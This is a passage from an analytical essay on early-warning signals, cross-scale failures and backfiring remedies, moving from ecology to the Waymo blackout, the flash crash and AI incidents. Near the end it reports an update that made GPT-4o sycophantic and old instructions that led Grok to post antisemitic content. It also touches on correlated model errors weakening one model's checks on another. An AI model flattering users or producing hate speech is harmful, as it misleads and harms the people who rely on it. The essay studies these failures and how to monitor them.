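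Poor data cause further errors. Alvarez-Martinez and Miramontes note that a new sensor with a different amount of measurement noise can create a trend in both variance and autocorrelation. In *The influence of data gaps and outliers on resilience indicators*, Liu, Morr and colleagues (2025) found that removing 1% of the values was enough to distort the relationship between the two statistics. One missing value removes a single observation from the variance but two neighbouring pairs from the autocorrelation, so the statistics no longer describe the same data. Outliers tend to lower the autocorrelation, which makes a system look more resilient than it is.

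Jäger and Füllsack (2019), in *Systematically false positives in early warning signal analysis*, identify classes of systems that always produce the signals despite having no threshold. *Lack of Critical Slowing Down Suggests that Financial Meltdowns Are Not Critical* reports that variability in financial markets rose before every known crash it examined, although the markets did not slow down as the theory requires. It also reports seven strong rises that no crash followed. Rising variance may therefore be worth investigating even where the theory doesn't apply, but it is weak grounds for an expensive intervention.

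Studying only the cases that ended badly makes warning signals look more reliable than they are. This is a form of the prosecutor's fallacy, which confuses the probability of the evidence given guilt with the probability of guilt given the evidence. Carl Boettiger and Alan Hastings described the ecological version in 2012. They simulated populations that could collapse only by bad luck and found apparent warning signals in the collapsed ones more often than chance would suggest, because a run of bad luck looks much like a slow recovery. *No evidence of critical slowing down in two endangered Hawaiian honeycreepers* points out that managers face the opposite situation, since they have a signal and do not know whether a collapse will follow.

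O'Brien and colleagues also tested EWSNet, a machine-learning detector, on the lake records. One version recognised 92% of the monthly series that led to a transition, but it also raised an alarm for 80% of those that did not. At those rates, it would raise about 234 alarms over all 286 series, and only about 40 of them would be correct. That is 17%, compared with 15% for choosing series at random. Another version, trained on rescaled data, missed 88% of the transitions.

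### Transitions that give no warning

In a noise-induced transition, one large disturbance or an unlucky series of them pushes the ball over the ridge while the valley keeps its shape. The average wait for this grows exponentially with the depth of the valley divided by the noise variance σ². If the exponent is 8 and σ² doubles, the exponent falls to 4 and the wait becomes about 55 times shorter, but the recovery rate stays the same. A single enormous shock, such as a forest fire or a heat wave that kills a coral reef, can also push the ball over the ridge.

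A rate-induced transition happens when a condition changes too fast for the system to keep up with its moving state of rest. The same change would have been harmless if it had happened slowly. In the compost bomb, an example from climate science, peat soil that warms slowly can release the extra heat its microbes produce. If the soil warms too fast, the heat builds up and speeds up the microbes, which then produce more heat. Since the system would be stable at every temperature along the way, recovery need not slow down beforehand.

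A system can approach a threshold slowly and still give no signal in the variable that people measure. Boerlijst, Oudman and de Roos (2013), in *Catastrophic Collapse Can Occur without Early Warning*, built fairly simple ecological models in which the usual statistics gave no warning. They found that the signal depends on the direction in which the system is losing stability, so a count of adults might show no warning if the slowing mainly affects the balance between adults and young. In other models, the valley gets narrower and steeper instead of shallower, and variance and autocorrelation fall as the threshold approaches, so an analyst who looks only for rising values would conclude that the system was becoming safer.

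### Detectors trained on simulations

Newer methods test for more than a rise in one statistic. Masuda's method, for example, checks whether variance is accelerating in the way theory predicts near a threshold or just rising in a straight line. In 100 runs of one simulated system, it detected the approaching threshold every time, but its estimates of the threshold's location were often far off.

Other researchers train neural networks on simulated collapses. In *Echoes Before Collapse*, Babazadeh Maghsoodlo, Anand and Bauch (2025) built a network to detect flickering, in which a system jumps back and forth between two states before it settles in the new one. Variance was mostly no better than guessing at distinguishing genuine flickering from simulations in which only the noise had grown, and the network did far better. The network detected flickering in three of the five real records that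 contained it.

Sevinchan, Roesch and colleagues (2026) describe a recent detector, TipPFN, in *In-context learning to predict critical transitions in dynamical systems*. It is a transformer, the type of network that underlies chatbots. The researchers trained it on about 3.7 million artificial tasks made from simulated systems, some of which were moving towards a threshold. For each time series, it estimates the remaining distance on a scale from 1 (far away) to 0 (at the threshold). A user can also give it a few example series from the same system with known distances.

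The tests measure how well each method ranks series by risk. A score of 1 means every series heading for a transition ranks above every series that is not, and random guessing would score 0.5. The first three rows below are averages over groups of systems.

| Test | Trend in variance | TipPFN, no examples | TipPFN, two examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three simulated systems of the kinds used in training | 0.60 | 0.87 | 0.95 |
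| Five simulated models based on real systems | 0.70 | 0.77 | 0.94 |
| Four simulated rate-induced transitions | 0.41 | 0.49 | 0.79 |
| Water flea populations that may die out | 0.54 | 0.50 | 0.83 |
| Brain recordings before epileptic seizures | 0.52 | 0.44 | 0.51 |
| Laboratory experiment on the onset of oscillations | 0.57 | 0.53 | 0.52 |

TipPFN is clearly better than variance in simulations, and with examples it can even recognise many rate-induced transitions. Part of this advantage comes from extra variables in the synthetic tests that carried information about the changing condition, as Sevinchan and colleagues acknowledge. The results on real data are much less impressive. With two examples, TipPFN worked well for the water fleas, but no method was much better than guessing for the seizures or, in the standard test, for the laboratory experiment. (More suitable examples did improve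 its results in the laboratory experiment.)

In a separate test without examples, TipPFN detected instability in a power grid two minutes before a blackout became apparent. That might be long enough for an automatic safeguard to act. But the test used only one record, which ended in a blackout, so it doesn't measure how often the detector would raise an alarm on a grid that kept working.

The dependence on examples is a serious limit for anyone running a new kind of system, because they may have no record of an earlier collapse. AI developers could produce examples by driving copies of a system to failure. However, TipPFN's scores fell when its examples came from a differently configured version of the same simulated system, so examples from an old AI model might not help much with its successor.

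### What a deployed AI system would need

The tests above used ecosystems, markets, laboratory experiments, a power grid and simulations, but no deployed AI systems. It is unclear whether the statistics would mean anything for such a system.

The main difficulty is that these statistics measure recovery, which makes sense only where past behaviour affects what happens next. This is the case when an agent works from its own notes, a company retrains a model on the model's own output, or a chatbot passes difficult cases to a limited number of staff. A model with fixed parameters that answers unrelated questions does not carry a mistake over from one customer to the next, so the autocorrelation of its errors will be close to zero however near it is to failing.

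In an invented example, a company's staff can handle 100 cases a day, and its chatbot normally sends them 80. A burst of 60 extra cases then takes three days to clear. If the chatbot becomes less reliable and sends 95 a day, the same burst takes twelve days. As the daily number of cases approaches 100, the backlog fluctuates more and more slowly. This closely resembles critical slowing down, but the slow variable is the daily number of cases, which the company can count directly.

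Suppose the operator of a system with real feedback doesn't know the slow variable. The operator would need more than 100 measurements in each period to tell an autocorrelation of 0.71 from one of 0.91 with reasonable confidence. At one measurement a day, each period would last over three months, and the developer may well have changed the model by then. Hourly measurements would take less than a week per period, but they would reflect the daily cycle of use, which the operator would have to remove first. The results can depend heavily on that step, as they did for the lake records.

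The disturbances also need to be small and roughly constant in strength. Varying user requests provide some disturbance, but a product launch, the start of a school term or an attack can make requests vary more, and variance would then rise even if the system were no closer to a tipping point.

A new model version starts a new series, because its normal variance and recovery rate may differ from the old one's. Changing the software that grades the answers has the same effect as changing a sensor. An operator could partly address these problems by sending a sample of the same requests to an unchanged copy of the system, which would serve the same purpose as Carpenter's reference lake. If the measurements change in both, the users have probably changed, and if they change only in the live system, the cause is more likely to be there.

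A company with many separate installations might not need a long time series. The method in *Baseline-referenced spatial early warning signals for tipping points on heterogeneous networks* (Bandara, Yu and Masuda, 2026) compares each part of a network with its own normal level, then measures how widely those differences are spread at a single moment. In simulations, it still worked when up to 80% of the parts were missing from the data. But those parts interacted and were under the same growing stress, whereas a chatbot's customers may have little connection to one another.

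The incidents already described give little reason to expect early-warning statistics to work well in AI deployment. Misrouting at Anthropic began with a small, sudden increase and grew after a deliberate traffic change, so there was no gradual loss of recovery to detect. In the inbox experiment, the agents deleted nothing before compaction, so there were no fluctuations to analyse. Google Flu Trends made errors in the same direction week after week. An analyst could have taken the resulting high autocorrelation as a sign of an approaching threshold, although there was no evidence of one.

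### Applying a small disturbance and timing the recovery

Someone who can disturb a system deliberately doesn't have to infer its recovery rate from random fluctuations. The tester applies the same small disturbance at regular intervals and measures how much of it remains after a fixed time t. Then

λ = ln(initial disturbance ÷ remaining disturbance) ÷ t

In the lake example, about 19% of a very small pulse of phosphorus remains after five units of time when the inflow is 0.04, and about 62% remains when it is 0.07. A few such tests could reveal a difference that would take hundreds of passive measurements to detect. Alvarez-Martinez and Miramontes recommend recovery experiments for this reason, and because changes in background noise affect the result much less. Annelies Veraart and colleagues showed in 2012 that the method works in the laboratory. They repeatedly diluted cultures of cyanobacteria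 under increasing light stress, and the cultures recovered more slowly as they approached collapse.

A test pulse can itself cause a collapse if it is too large. At an inflow of 0.073, the clear lake can absorb a sudden load of only 0.06, so a pulse of 0.07 would be enough. Test pulses also can't be used to predict a large outside shock, or a rate-induced transition if the tester waits for conditions to settle before each test.

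AI developers can avoid most of the danger by disturbing a copy of the agent. They could put a harmless error into the copy's notes, such as the wrong name for a test folder, and count how many steps it takes to correct the error after one, ten and thirty compactions. If the count keeps growing, the agent is losing its ability to recover, even if it still finishes its tasks. The test would be less useful for a lost instruction like Summer Yue's, because a rule can disappear in a single compaction without recovery slowing first.

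A copy of the model doesn't include the people around it, whose work sometimes restores the system. In the invented example of the bus company, an employee kept the chatbot's documents current by deleting old ones. The company could have planted a harmless outdated document every month, perhaps the former opening hours of a closed ticket office, and timed how long it took someone to remove it. While the employee worked there, this might have taken a few days. After the employee left, the document would have stayed, and the company could have noticed within a month or two, while few of its real documents were out of date.

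## Interactions between small-scale and large-scale processes

Tests on a single copy of an AI system can miss failures that appear only when many copies run at once. Ecologists have the same difficulty when they study one tree or one field. They attribute many such failures to cross-scale interactions, such as the link between world grain prices and the algae in a lake.

### How a local fire becomes a regional one

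Peters, Pielke and colleagues, in *Cross-scale interactions, nonlinearities, and forecasting catastrophic events*, a 2004 paper, divide a spreading event into four stages. Their main example is a forest fire:

1. Lightning sets fire to a tree. The fire either goes out or catches.
2. The fire spreads within one patch of forest, at a speed that depends on the leaves, the fuel on the ground and the local weather.
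3. The fire spreads from patch to patch. Its speed now depends mainly on how well fuel connects the patches.
4. The fire changes the weather. Hot air rises from it, and the low pressure underneath draws in wind, which feeds the flames and carries burning material ahead of them.

A threshold separates each stage from the next. Here the word means the point at which a different process takes control of the rate of spread. Peters and colleagues express this as a sum:

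dY/dt = g + f(Y) + D(Y) + c(Y)

Y is the area on fire, and each of the four terms stands for one stage. All four depend on outside conditions such as drought. Only the first term, g, doesn't depend on Y, because a large fire doesn't make lightning more likely. As Y grows, the terms further to the right matter more.

Colorado's Hayman fire of 2002 reached the fourth stage. It spread to about 24,000 hectares within several hours, under a cloud about 6.4 km high and with gusts of 82 km/h. Foresters had thinned trees and burned undergrowth in parts of the area. These treatments normally slow a fire's spread between patches, but they made little difference during those hours.

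Farmland can go through similar stages. In the 1930s, wind carried soil from the Great Plains to cities hundreds of kilometres away. People had already seen local crop failures that left soil bare, and comparable regional winds and droughts. Peters and colleagues argue that neither record was enough to forecast the dust storms, because the storms depended on bare soil and weather interacting over a very large area.

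The framework is better at explaining events than predicting them. Peters and colleagues applied the stages to past fires, and they accept that accurate forecasts may remain impossible even for someone who understands the interactions.

### How it differs from a plain cascade

In a plain cascade, such as a row of falling dominoes, each step causes the next in the same way, so someone who times the first ten dominoes can predict when the thousandth will fall. In a cross-scale interaction, the way each step causes the next changes as the event grows. A forest fire can grow large enough to make its own wind, so the burning of the first hundred trees is a poor guide to how the fire will behave after that.

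Ecologists don't always separate the two. *Cross–Scale Interactions and Changing Pattern–Process Relationships* (Peters, Bestelmeyer and Turner, 2007) uses "cascading" for any small process that grows into a large one. It also describes large processes overriding small ones, as when a long regional drought causes so much erosion that the grass cover in any one field hardly matters. According to the paper, a researcher can group similar places and add up the results if nothing important moves between places. If soil, fire or animals move between them, the researcher has to model the connections.

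In *Recursive Governance*, Narayanan and Nagaraj (2026) give an example of a plain cascade among AI agents. They simulated a financial institution with 17 agents, some of which used the output of others. When one important agent failed, their software blocked the six agents that depended on it, directly or indirectly, and left the other ten running. Anyone with a map of the dependencies could have predicted that result.

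Cross-scale interactions can also be tested statistically. In 2014 Patricia Soranno and colleagues studied whether the effect of wetlands on a lake's phosphorus depends on farming in the surrounding region. Wetlands can trap phosphorus, but they can also release it. The researchers used a multilevel regression, which in simplified form has two equations:

phosphorus in a lake = A + B × (wetland near the lake) + error

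B = C + D × (farmland in the region) + error

If D isn't zero, there is a cross-scale interaction, meaning that regional farmland changes the effect of local wetland. Suppose, with invented numbers, that C is 2 and D is −0.05 for each percentage point of farmland. B is then 1.5 in a region with 10% farmland and −1 in a region with 60%, so a policy based on a study of the first region would be wrong for the second. Soranno's group found that the effect of wetlands varied between regions, and that farmland accounted for part of the variation.

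Wagner, Fergus and colleagues (2016), in *The statistical power to detect cross-scale interactions at macroscales*, simulated such studies and found that the number of regions mattered more than the number of lakes in each. A company could use the same regression to test whether a city-wide disruption changes how well its cars handle a junction, but it would need data from many disruptions, and millions of ordinary trips in one city would not replace them.

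### The San Francisco blackout

On December 20, 2025, a substation fire cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco. Traffic lights failed, and many Waymo driverless taxis stopped in the streets. Fortune (2025) reported that some stopped with their hazard lights blinking and others stopped in the middle of intersections, where other cars had to swerve around them.

Waymo's cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns, but sometimes a car asks a person at a remote centre to confirm that it can proceed, and waits for the answer. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), the company introduced these confirmations as a precaution in its early deployment, and they worked in smaller outages. In a larger outage, the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals, but so many requests arrived together that a backlog formed.

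Waymo later reported the timing to California's utilities regulator (Waymo, 2026). Between noon and 11 pm, 829 of its cars spent some time in the affected area. Some signals were dark by noon, but the cars had no notable trouble with them for about five hours. At about 5 pm requests rose well above their usual level, and at about 5:55 the company suspended the service. Over the whole period the cars made 1,593 stops that lasted two minutes or more and counted as needing outside help. Waymo notes that some of these stops had other causes, such as ordinary congestion.

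The effects reached well beyond Waymo's passengers. SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, reports that people had to retrieve at least 63 cars by hand and that at least three cars obstructed emergency services. One ambulance was delayed by 40 minutes. According to KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures*, dispatchers called Waymo's first-responder line 31 times, and emergency staff once waited on hold for 53 minutes.

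It isn't entirely clear why the trouble began around 5 pm. The Voice of San Francisco reported that Waymo's Chinmay Jain, speaking at a city hearing, attributed it to the scale of the blackout as it continued into the evening, combined with the cars' caution at unlit traffic signals. The sun also set a few minutes before five that day, so poor light may have made the cars' readings of their surroundings less certain.

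Under the sorting rule, this case is mainly a cross-scale interaction. A confirmation request from one car is harmless, and requests become a problem only when a city-wide event causes hundreds of cars to make them at once. A slow change probably contributed, since Waymo has said it is refining the confirmations to match its "current scale". Dated figures for the number of cars per remote helper would settle whether it did, but Waymo declined to disclose the ratio at the hearing.

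### A queue in which no car is faulty

Such a rule can fail abruptly. In an invented example, a company has 800 cars and enough remote staff to answer 600 requests an hour. On a normal day each car makes one request every two hours, or 400 an hour in total, and nobody waits long. During a blackout each car makes six requests an hour, and demand rises to 4,800.

If requests kept arriving at that rate, 4,200 would be unanswered after an hour, and a new one would wait seven hours. This exaggerates the problem, because a car waiting for an answer stands still and makes no further requests, so 800 cars can never have more than 800 requests in the queue.

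A better calculation includes the number of waiting cars, q. Only the other 800 − q cars make new requests, so the queue grows by 6 × (800 − q) − 600 cars an hour. It stops growing when q reaches 700, with seven in eight cars stationary and each waiting 70 minutes for an answer. The queue grows quickly, reaching about 440 cars after ten minutes and 665 after half an hour.

| Requests per moving car per hour | Demand if every car is moving | Cars waiting once the queue settles | Wait |
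|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 400 an hour | Almost none | Very short |
| 1 | 800 an hour | 200 | 20 minutes |
| 2 | 1,600 an hour | 500 | 50 minutes |
| 6 | 4,800 an hour | 700 | 70 minutes |

The threshold is 0.75 requests per car per hour, the rate at which demand equals the staff's capacity. Above that rate, a small increase in each car's caution strands a large part of the fleet, even though every car follows its rule correctly.

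Experience with a smaller fleet or a smaller outage would have been misleading. The same staff could only just keep up with 100 cars in the same blackout. With all 800 cars in service, an outage affecting only 30 of them would raise demand to 565 an hour, which is still within capacity.

The calculation leaves out how stopped cars affect traffic. Stanford CIS, a centre for internet law, pointed to images from the blackout in which robotaxis blocked other robotaxis. Staff may have to free such cars in a particular order, which is difficult if the software and the remote helpers treat each car separately. This resembles the fourth stage of a fire, since the stopped cars change the conditions that other cars face.

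### The flash crash of 2010

The best-measured precedent is the US stock market crash of May 6, 2010, when share prices plunged and largely recovered within about half an hour. Exchanges record the time of every trade, so the Commodity Futures Trading Commission and the Securities and Exchange Commission could reconstruct the crash in *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010*.

At 2:32 pm, a mutual fund company began to sell 75,000 futures contracts tied to the S&P 500 share index, worth about $4.1 billion. The company had set its program to sell at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price. The sale took about 20 minutes, while an earlier sale of the same size, which took account of price and time, had taken more than five hours.

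High-frequency traders, whose computers buy and sell within fractions of a second, bought many of the contracts and then began reselling them to one another. In one 14-second period, they traded more than 27,000 contracts but bought only about 200 more than they sold. This trading added to the volume, and according to the regulators, the fund's program responded by selling faster. The contract's price fell by more than 5% in about four and a half minutes.

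At 2:45:28 an automatic safeguard at the futures exchange paused trading in the contract for five seconds. Buyers returned, and the price began to recover. In a separate crisis in individual shares, many firms' trading systems paused or withdrew as a precaution when prices moved sharply. This was sensible for each firm but left some shares with almost no buyers. More than 20,000 trades in over 300 securities took place at prices at least 60% away from the securities' values minutes earlier. The exchanges and regulators later cancelled these trades.

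Even with such detailed records, people still disagree about what started the crash and how much the fund's program contributed. CME, which runs the futures exchange, responded to the regulators' explanation by saying that the fund's sales were less than 9% of the volume in those minutes, and that more than half of them took place while the price was rising again. In 2015 US prosecutors charged Navinder Sarao, a London trader, with placing large orders that day that he intended to cancel. He pleaded guilty to fraud and manipulation charges the following year. The regulators' report had not mentioned him.

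The crash clearly required an interaction between individual programs and the whole market. Each program reacted to market conditions that all the programs together produced. Testing any one program against recorded prices from an ordinary day would have missed this, because recorded prices don't react to the program.

### The same error in many cars

Waymo's trouble on freeways began with individual cars misjudging road closures. Roads & Bridges' *Why Did Waymo Pull Its Robotaxis Off Highways?* counts 13 cases in federal records in which cars drove into closed construction areas. In the six Phoenix cases, the cars failed to recognise signs for closed ramps. In the seven San Francisco Bay Area cases, some cars entered while avoiding other hazards, and others failed to recognise the construction zone.

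Waymo suspended freeway driving in Phoenix. In May 2026 it announced a wider pause, saying this would give it time to build "recent technical learnings" into its software, according to SFist (2026). ABC7 News' *10 freeway closure* reports that Waymo also recalled more than 3,800 robotaxis. The company later returned to the freeways.

On November 5, three Waymo cars entered an active construction closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame. The next day, another tried to pass highway patrol vehicles that were holding back traffic in San Francisco. On November 11, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred the company's driverless cars from all the state's freeways. It found that repeated entries into construction zones posed an "imminent hazard" (Associated Press, *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways*, 2026), despite earlier corrective actions (Paoletto, *California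 bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*, 2026). Waymo said that the Route 101 entries caused no injuries or collisions. It also paused freeway rides in its other markets, Phoenix, Miami and Austin (Potter, *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*).

Shared software makes such errors come in groups. Suppose a driver has a 1% chance of misreading a particular closure. If three drivers make mistakes independently, all three will misread it one time in a million. Three cars with the same software, facing the same signs in the same light, might all misread it almost 1% of the time. Sharing the software doesn't change the average number of errors, but it makes several at once far more likely.

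Simultaneous errors become a cross-scale interaction when they use up something the cars share, such as remote help or road space. There is no sign that this happened on Route 101. A single car in a construction zone already endangers the workers there, so the freeway incidents do not meet the test for a cross-scale interaction. The closest main label is an intervention surprise, because Waymo had changed its software and returned to the freeways expecting that the cars could now handle closures. This label also fits poorly, because the changes probably just failed to prevent the new entries into construction zones rather than causing them.

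### Mistakes that different models share

A company could try to avoid grouped errors by using models from several developers. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), by Elliot Kim and colleagues, tested how different such models are by comparing more than 350 of them on two public leaderboards and a task that involved screening job applications. On one leaderboard, when two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time. On a question with four options, two models that picked wrong answers at random would agree a third of the time.

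Models agreed more when they had the same developer or a similar design, but the larger and more accurate models made highly correlated errors even when their developers and designs differed. Those models are out of date, and multiple-choice questions are a narrow test, but the result suggests that using one model to check another may catch fewer errors than it would if their errors were independent. For example, if two models each miss 10% of faulty answers independently, 1% get past both, but if the second model misses half of those the first missed, 5% do.

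Several agents can also fail together because of how they communicate. In *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (2025), Mert Cemri and colleagues identified 14 types of failure in about 150 records of agent teams at work, then used a language model to label more than 1,600 records from seven systems. Roughly a third of the failures were breakdowns between agents, such as one agent ignoring another's information or failing to ask about an unclear request.

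In *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (2025), Yubin Kim and colleagues tested 180 combinations of models, tasks and team structures. Teams of agents that worked separately amplified errors about 17-fold compared with a single agent, while teams with a central coordinator amplified them about fourfold. Teams did much better than a single agent on work that divides easily into parts. On tasks where each step depended on the one before, every team structure did worse than a single agent, by 39% to 70%.

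Most of these experiments involved small teams on set tasks, so they are evidence about faulty handovers and simple cascades. They provide little evidence about what happens when thousands of agents compete for the same staff, website or market. The blackout and the flash crash are still better evidence about that kind of competition.

### Monitoring the whole fleet

During the blackout, a monitor checking one car at a time would have shown only working cars waiting for answers. The useful measurements were fleet-wide totals, above all the number of open requests compared with the number staff could answer. Waymo has since added an alert for sudden increases in requests about dark signals, and Waymo can also mark a region as blacked out so cars there need to ask less often. In the invented queue, more than half the fleet is stuck after ten minutes, so an alert would need to trigger an automatic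 response.

From noon, Waymo could have counted the cars driving among dark traffic signals, which would have given an earlier warning. On the freeways, fleet totals would have added little, because a single car entering a construction zone is already reason to investigate.

Operators also need a map of what their systems share. Narayanan and Nagaraj propose software that scans each agent's settings to find which agents it relies on and which version of the underlying model it uses, then updates the map when these change. But a map of which agents use each other's output would show Waymo's cars as hundreds of unconnected points. Waymo's map would also have to include the remote staff, the telephone line for first responders and the depots, some of which also lost power on the day of the blackout. For the freeway incidents, the most important thing to record would be the software version,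 which would have shown that a missed sign in Phoenix could be a warning for every city where cars ran the same version. A map would have helped less before the flash crash, because no firm could see how its competitors' programs would react.

A joint stress test, in which a company simulates many copies of a system together with everything they share, would have helped most with the blackout. Waymo could have simulated its San Francisco fleet with a third of the city's traffic lights off and counted the requests. It might even have been enough to multiply the number of cars by the expected requests per car and compare the result with how many the staff could handle. The freeway error needed a more ordinary test, with one simulated car and a wide variety of closures. A realistic test of the 2010 market would have required rival firms to share their trading programs with a regulator, or at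 least run them in the same simulation.

Pooling records from a system's different uses can expose an error that is rare in each use. *Large language models require a new form of oversight* (Kellogg, Ye and colleagues, 2025) recommends that hospitals monitor a model by capability, such as summarising or translating, instead of by task. In the paper's hypothetical example, a hospital uses a model to summarise hospital stays, draft notes from appointments and write instructions for patients going home. The model occasionally omits something in each task. The hospital has to combine the records from all three tasks to see that the omissions occur when the input is too long.

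Pooling also reveals a shared fault sooner. Suppose each of the three services normally has four omissions a week, and a fault raises this to six in all of them. With the CUSUM settings used earlier, detecting the change would take about ten weeks from one service's count and about five from the pooled count. But pooling makes a fault in only one service harder to see, so the hospital should keep the separate counts as well. Kellogg and colleagues have not tested their proposal on real failures. On the freeways, pooling would have put the Phoenix and Bay Area entries in one list of 13. It would not have helped in the blackout, where the individual requests were not errors.

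Some limits act on the whole system at once. The five-second pause in 2010 is the best example, because the recovery began right after it. But the pause covered only one futures contract, and the trouble in individual shares continued. Regulators later introduced automatic pauses for individual shares, and then limits on how far a share's price can move within a few minutes.

A robotaxi company could limit the number of its cars in an area without working signals. In the invented example, the safe number is at most 100, and fewer if some of the fleet is working elsewhere. The company could also close a stretch of freeway to all its cars as soon as one enters a construction zone. This might have kept the second and third cars out on November 5, if they arrived after the first. Public authorities can also impose some limits. California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight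 and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* describes emergency zones that driverless cars must leave and may not enter during an incident.

Limits of this kind have to take effect early. Peters and colleagues note that thinning small patches of forest can prevent a large fire without treating the whole landscape, but only if foresters do it before the fire starts to spread quickly. The software equivalent is to install an update in a small part of the fleet first, so that a new error cannot appear in every car on the same day. This would not have prevented the blackout backlog, because the confirmation rule had been in use for years and had worked well in smaller outages.

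## Interventions that backfire

Waymo's confirmation requests were a precaution, but during the blackout they helped strand the cars. Ecologists know of many remedies that backfired in a similar way. They also count remedies that did nothing as intervention surprises, as in Doak's example of the protected reefs.

### Spraying against spruce budworm

The spruce budworm is a North American moth whose caterpillars eat the needles of spruce and balsam fir. It is usually rare, but every few decades it multiplies and kills mature fir over large areas. The Canadian province of New Brunswick, which relied on its pulp and paper mills, sprayed its forests with insecticide almost every year for about four decades, starting in 1952.

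The spraying succeeded at first in keeping trees alive. But *Surprise is Here*, Environment Canada's summary of a talk by Holling, reports that it left the forest with less variety in its species, genes and layout. The paper industry also came to depend more heavily on it. A natural outbreak kills old fir and lets young trees replace it, whereas spraying preserved the old fir that the budworm thrives on.

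In 1978 Donald Ludwig, Dixon Jones and Holling described the mechanism with a model that, in scaled form, is

dx/dt = rx(1 − x/k) − x²/(1 + x²)

Here x is the number of caterpillars per unit of foliage. The first term is their growth, which stops when x reaches k and food runs out. The second is the number that birds and other predators eat, which levels off because they can eat only so many. As the trees grow, r rises, since the same birds have to search more foliage.

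With k = 10, predators can keep the budworm rare until r passes about 0.56. The budworm density, x, then climbs from about 1.1 to about 7.7. The outbreak ends only when r falls below about 0.38, normally because the trees die. Insecticide lowers x, the fast variable, but it also saves the foliage, which keeps r, the slow variable, high. The caterpillars multiply again, and people have to spray again. If they stop, a large area of old fir is exposed at once.

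It is hard to measure how much risk the spraying added. The nearest thing to a comparison is Cape Breton Island, where Nova Scotia's government decided against insecticide in the 1970s. The island lost most of its mature fir within a few years, and then the outbreak ended. New Brunswick kept far more wood but had to continue spraying. This fits Holling's account, although the two forests differed in other ways, and a mill owner could reasonably have preferred New Brunswick's result.

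### Three remedies with no measurable effect

The most direct statistical test of such interventions comes from Filbee-Dexter, Symons and colleagues (2018), in *Quantifying ecological and social drivers of ecological surprise*. They studied three ecosystems, each with more than 30 years of data:

- Cod in Canada's Bay of Fundy, where managers cut the quota to 6% of its initial level after the stock declined.
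- Algae in Missisquoi Bay, part of Lake Champlain on the US–Canadian border, where regulators limited the phosphorus entering the water.
- Mountain pine beetles in British Columbia, where the authorities raised logging quotas so that companies could salvage infested trees.

The researchers used structural equation models, which fit several regressions together so that one variable can affect another directly or through a third. Each path between two variables has a coefficient, and a coefficient of 0.5 means that when the first variable rises by one standard deviation, the second rises by half a standard deviation if the other modelled causes stay the same. Asterisks mark the statistically significant paths below. The "resource" is the amount of cod, the amount of algae or the area of infested forest.

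| Path | Cod | Algae | Pine beetle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Official limit → harvest | 0.87* | Not measured | −0.09* |
| Harvest, or for algae the limit → resource | 0.06 | 0.19 | −0.09 |
| Wider ecosystem → resource | 0.85* | 0.64* | −0.03 |
| Last year's resource → this year's | Not included | Not included | 0.88* |

Filbee-Dexter and colleagues conclude that people responded to management but the ecosystems did not. This was clearest in the cod fishery, where fishers caught less when the quota fell, but the amount of cod depended mainly on a food web that small fish and invertebrates had come to dominate. In the forest, harvests were slightly lower when quotas were high, probably because loggers couldn't cut trees fast enough to meet them. The area of infested forest depended mostly on the area infested the year before. For the lake, the researchers had no measure of what polluters did, so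 they couldn't tell whether the rule changed anyone's behaviour.

The lack of an effect on the resource is also weaker evidence than it looks. The models compare each year's harvest with the same year's resource, although a fish stock may need many years to respond. In the lake, a limit on phosphorus should reduce algae mainly by reducing the phosphorus in the water. But the model includes no path from the limit to that phosphorus, and it holds the phosphorus constant when it estimates the limit's effect, so the estimate leaves out any benefit from cleaner water.

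So the study is good evidence that these interventions brought no quick recovery, but poor evidence that limits on fishing or pollution don't matter. Filbee-Dexter and colleagues attribute the ecosystems' state partly to earlier management. They recommend acting sooner and on more of the ecosystem, for example by planting more varied forests or by cutting cod quotas when other fish stocks first show signs of overfishing.

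### An update that made ChatGPT flatter its users

On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT. The new version was sycophantic, flattering users and agreeing with them too readily. It also fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI explained in its first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had wanted the model's personality to feel more intuitive and effective, but had focused too much on short-term feedback.

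OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how an update may have made a model more sycophantic. During training, the company rates a model's responses using several reward signals and adjusts the model to make highly rated responses more likely. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, changed how memory was used, and included fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

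The company's standard test results looked good. In an A/B test, which gives two versions to different users at the same time, the small group with the new version seemed to like it. But no test in the release process measured sycophancy, even though OpenAI's published rules for its models discouraged it and staff had discussed the risk. Some expert testers felt the model was slightly off. OpenAI released it anyway because users had responded well, and later called this "the wrong call". As in New Brunswick, the figures people were watching quickly showed the benefit but not the harm.

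By Sunday, April 27, OpenAI staff could see the problem. That night they changed the model's standing instructions, and on Monday they began to restore the previous version, which took about 24 hours. The full reversal came four or five days after the release, in a product that 500 million people used each week. OpenAI had expected the update to be "fairly subtle" and so had not announced it in advance. Under the sorting rule, the episode is an intervention surprise, and it is unusually well documented.

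### Old instructions that returned to Grok

Grok, a chatbot built by Elon Musk's company xAI, replies to posts on the social network X. On July 8, 2025, it posted antisemitic comments and praise for Hitler, in some cases without any prompting. Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) reports xAI's explanation that a code update at about 11 pm Pacific time on July 7 had unexpectedly brought back a set of old instructions.

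xAI ran ablations, tests that remove parts of a system to see what each one does, and identified three instructions that mattered. One told Grok to be blunt and not to fear offending "people who are politically correct", another told it to reflect the tone and context of a post, and the third told it to reply like a human and stay engaging. In a thread that already contained hate speech, matching the tone produced more hate speech.

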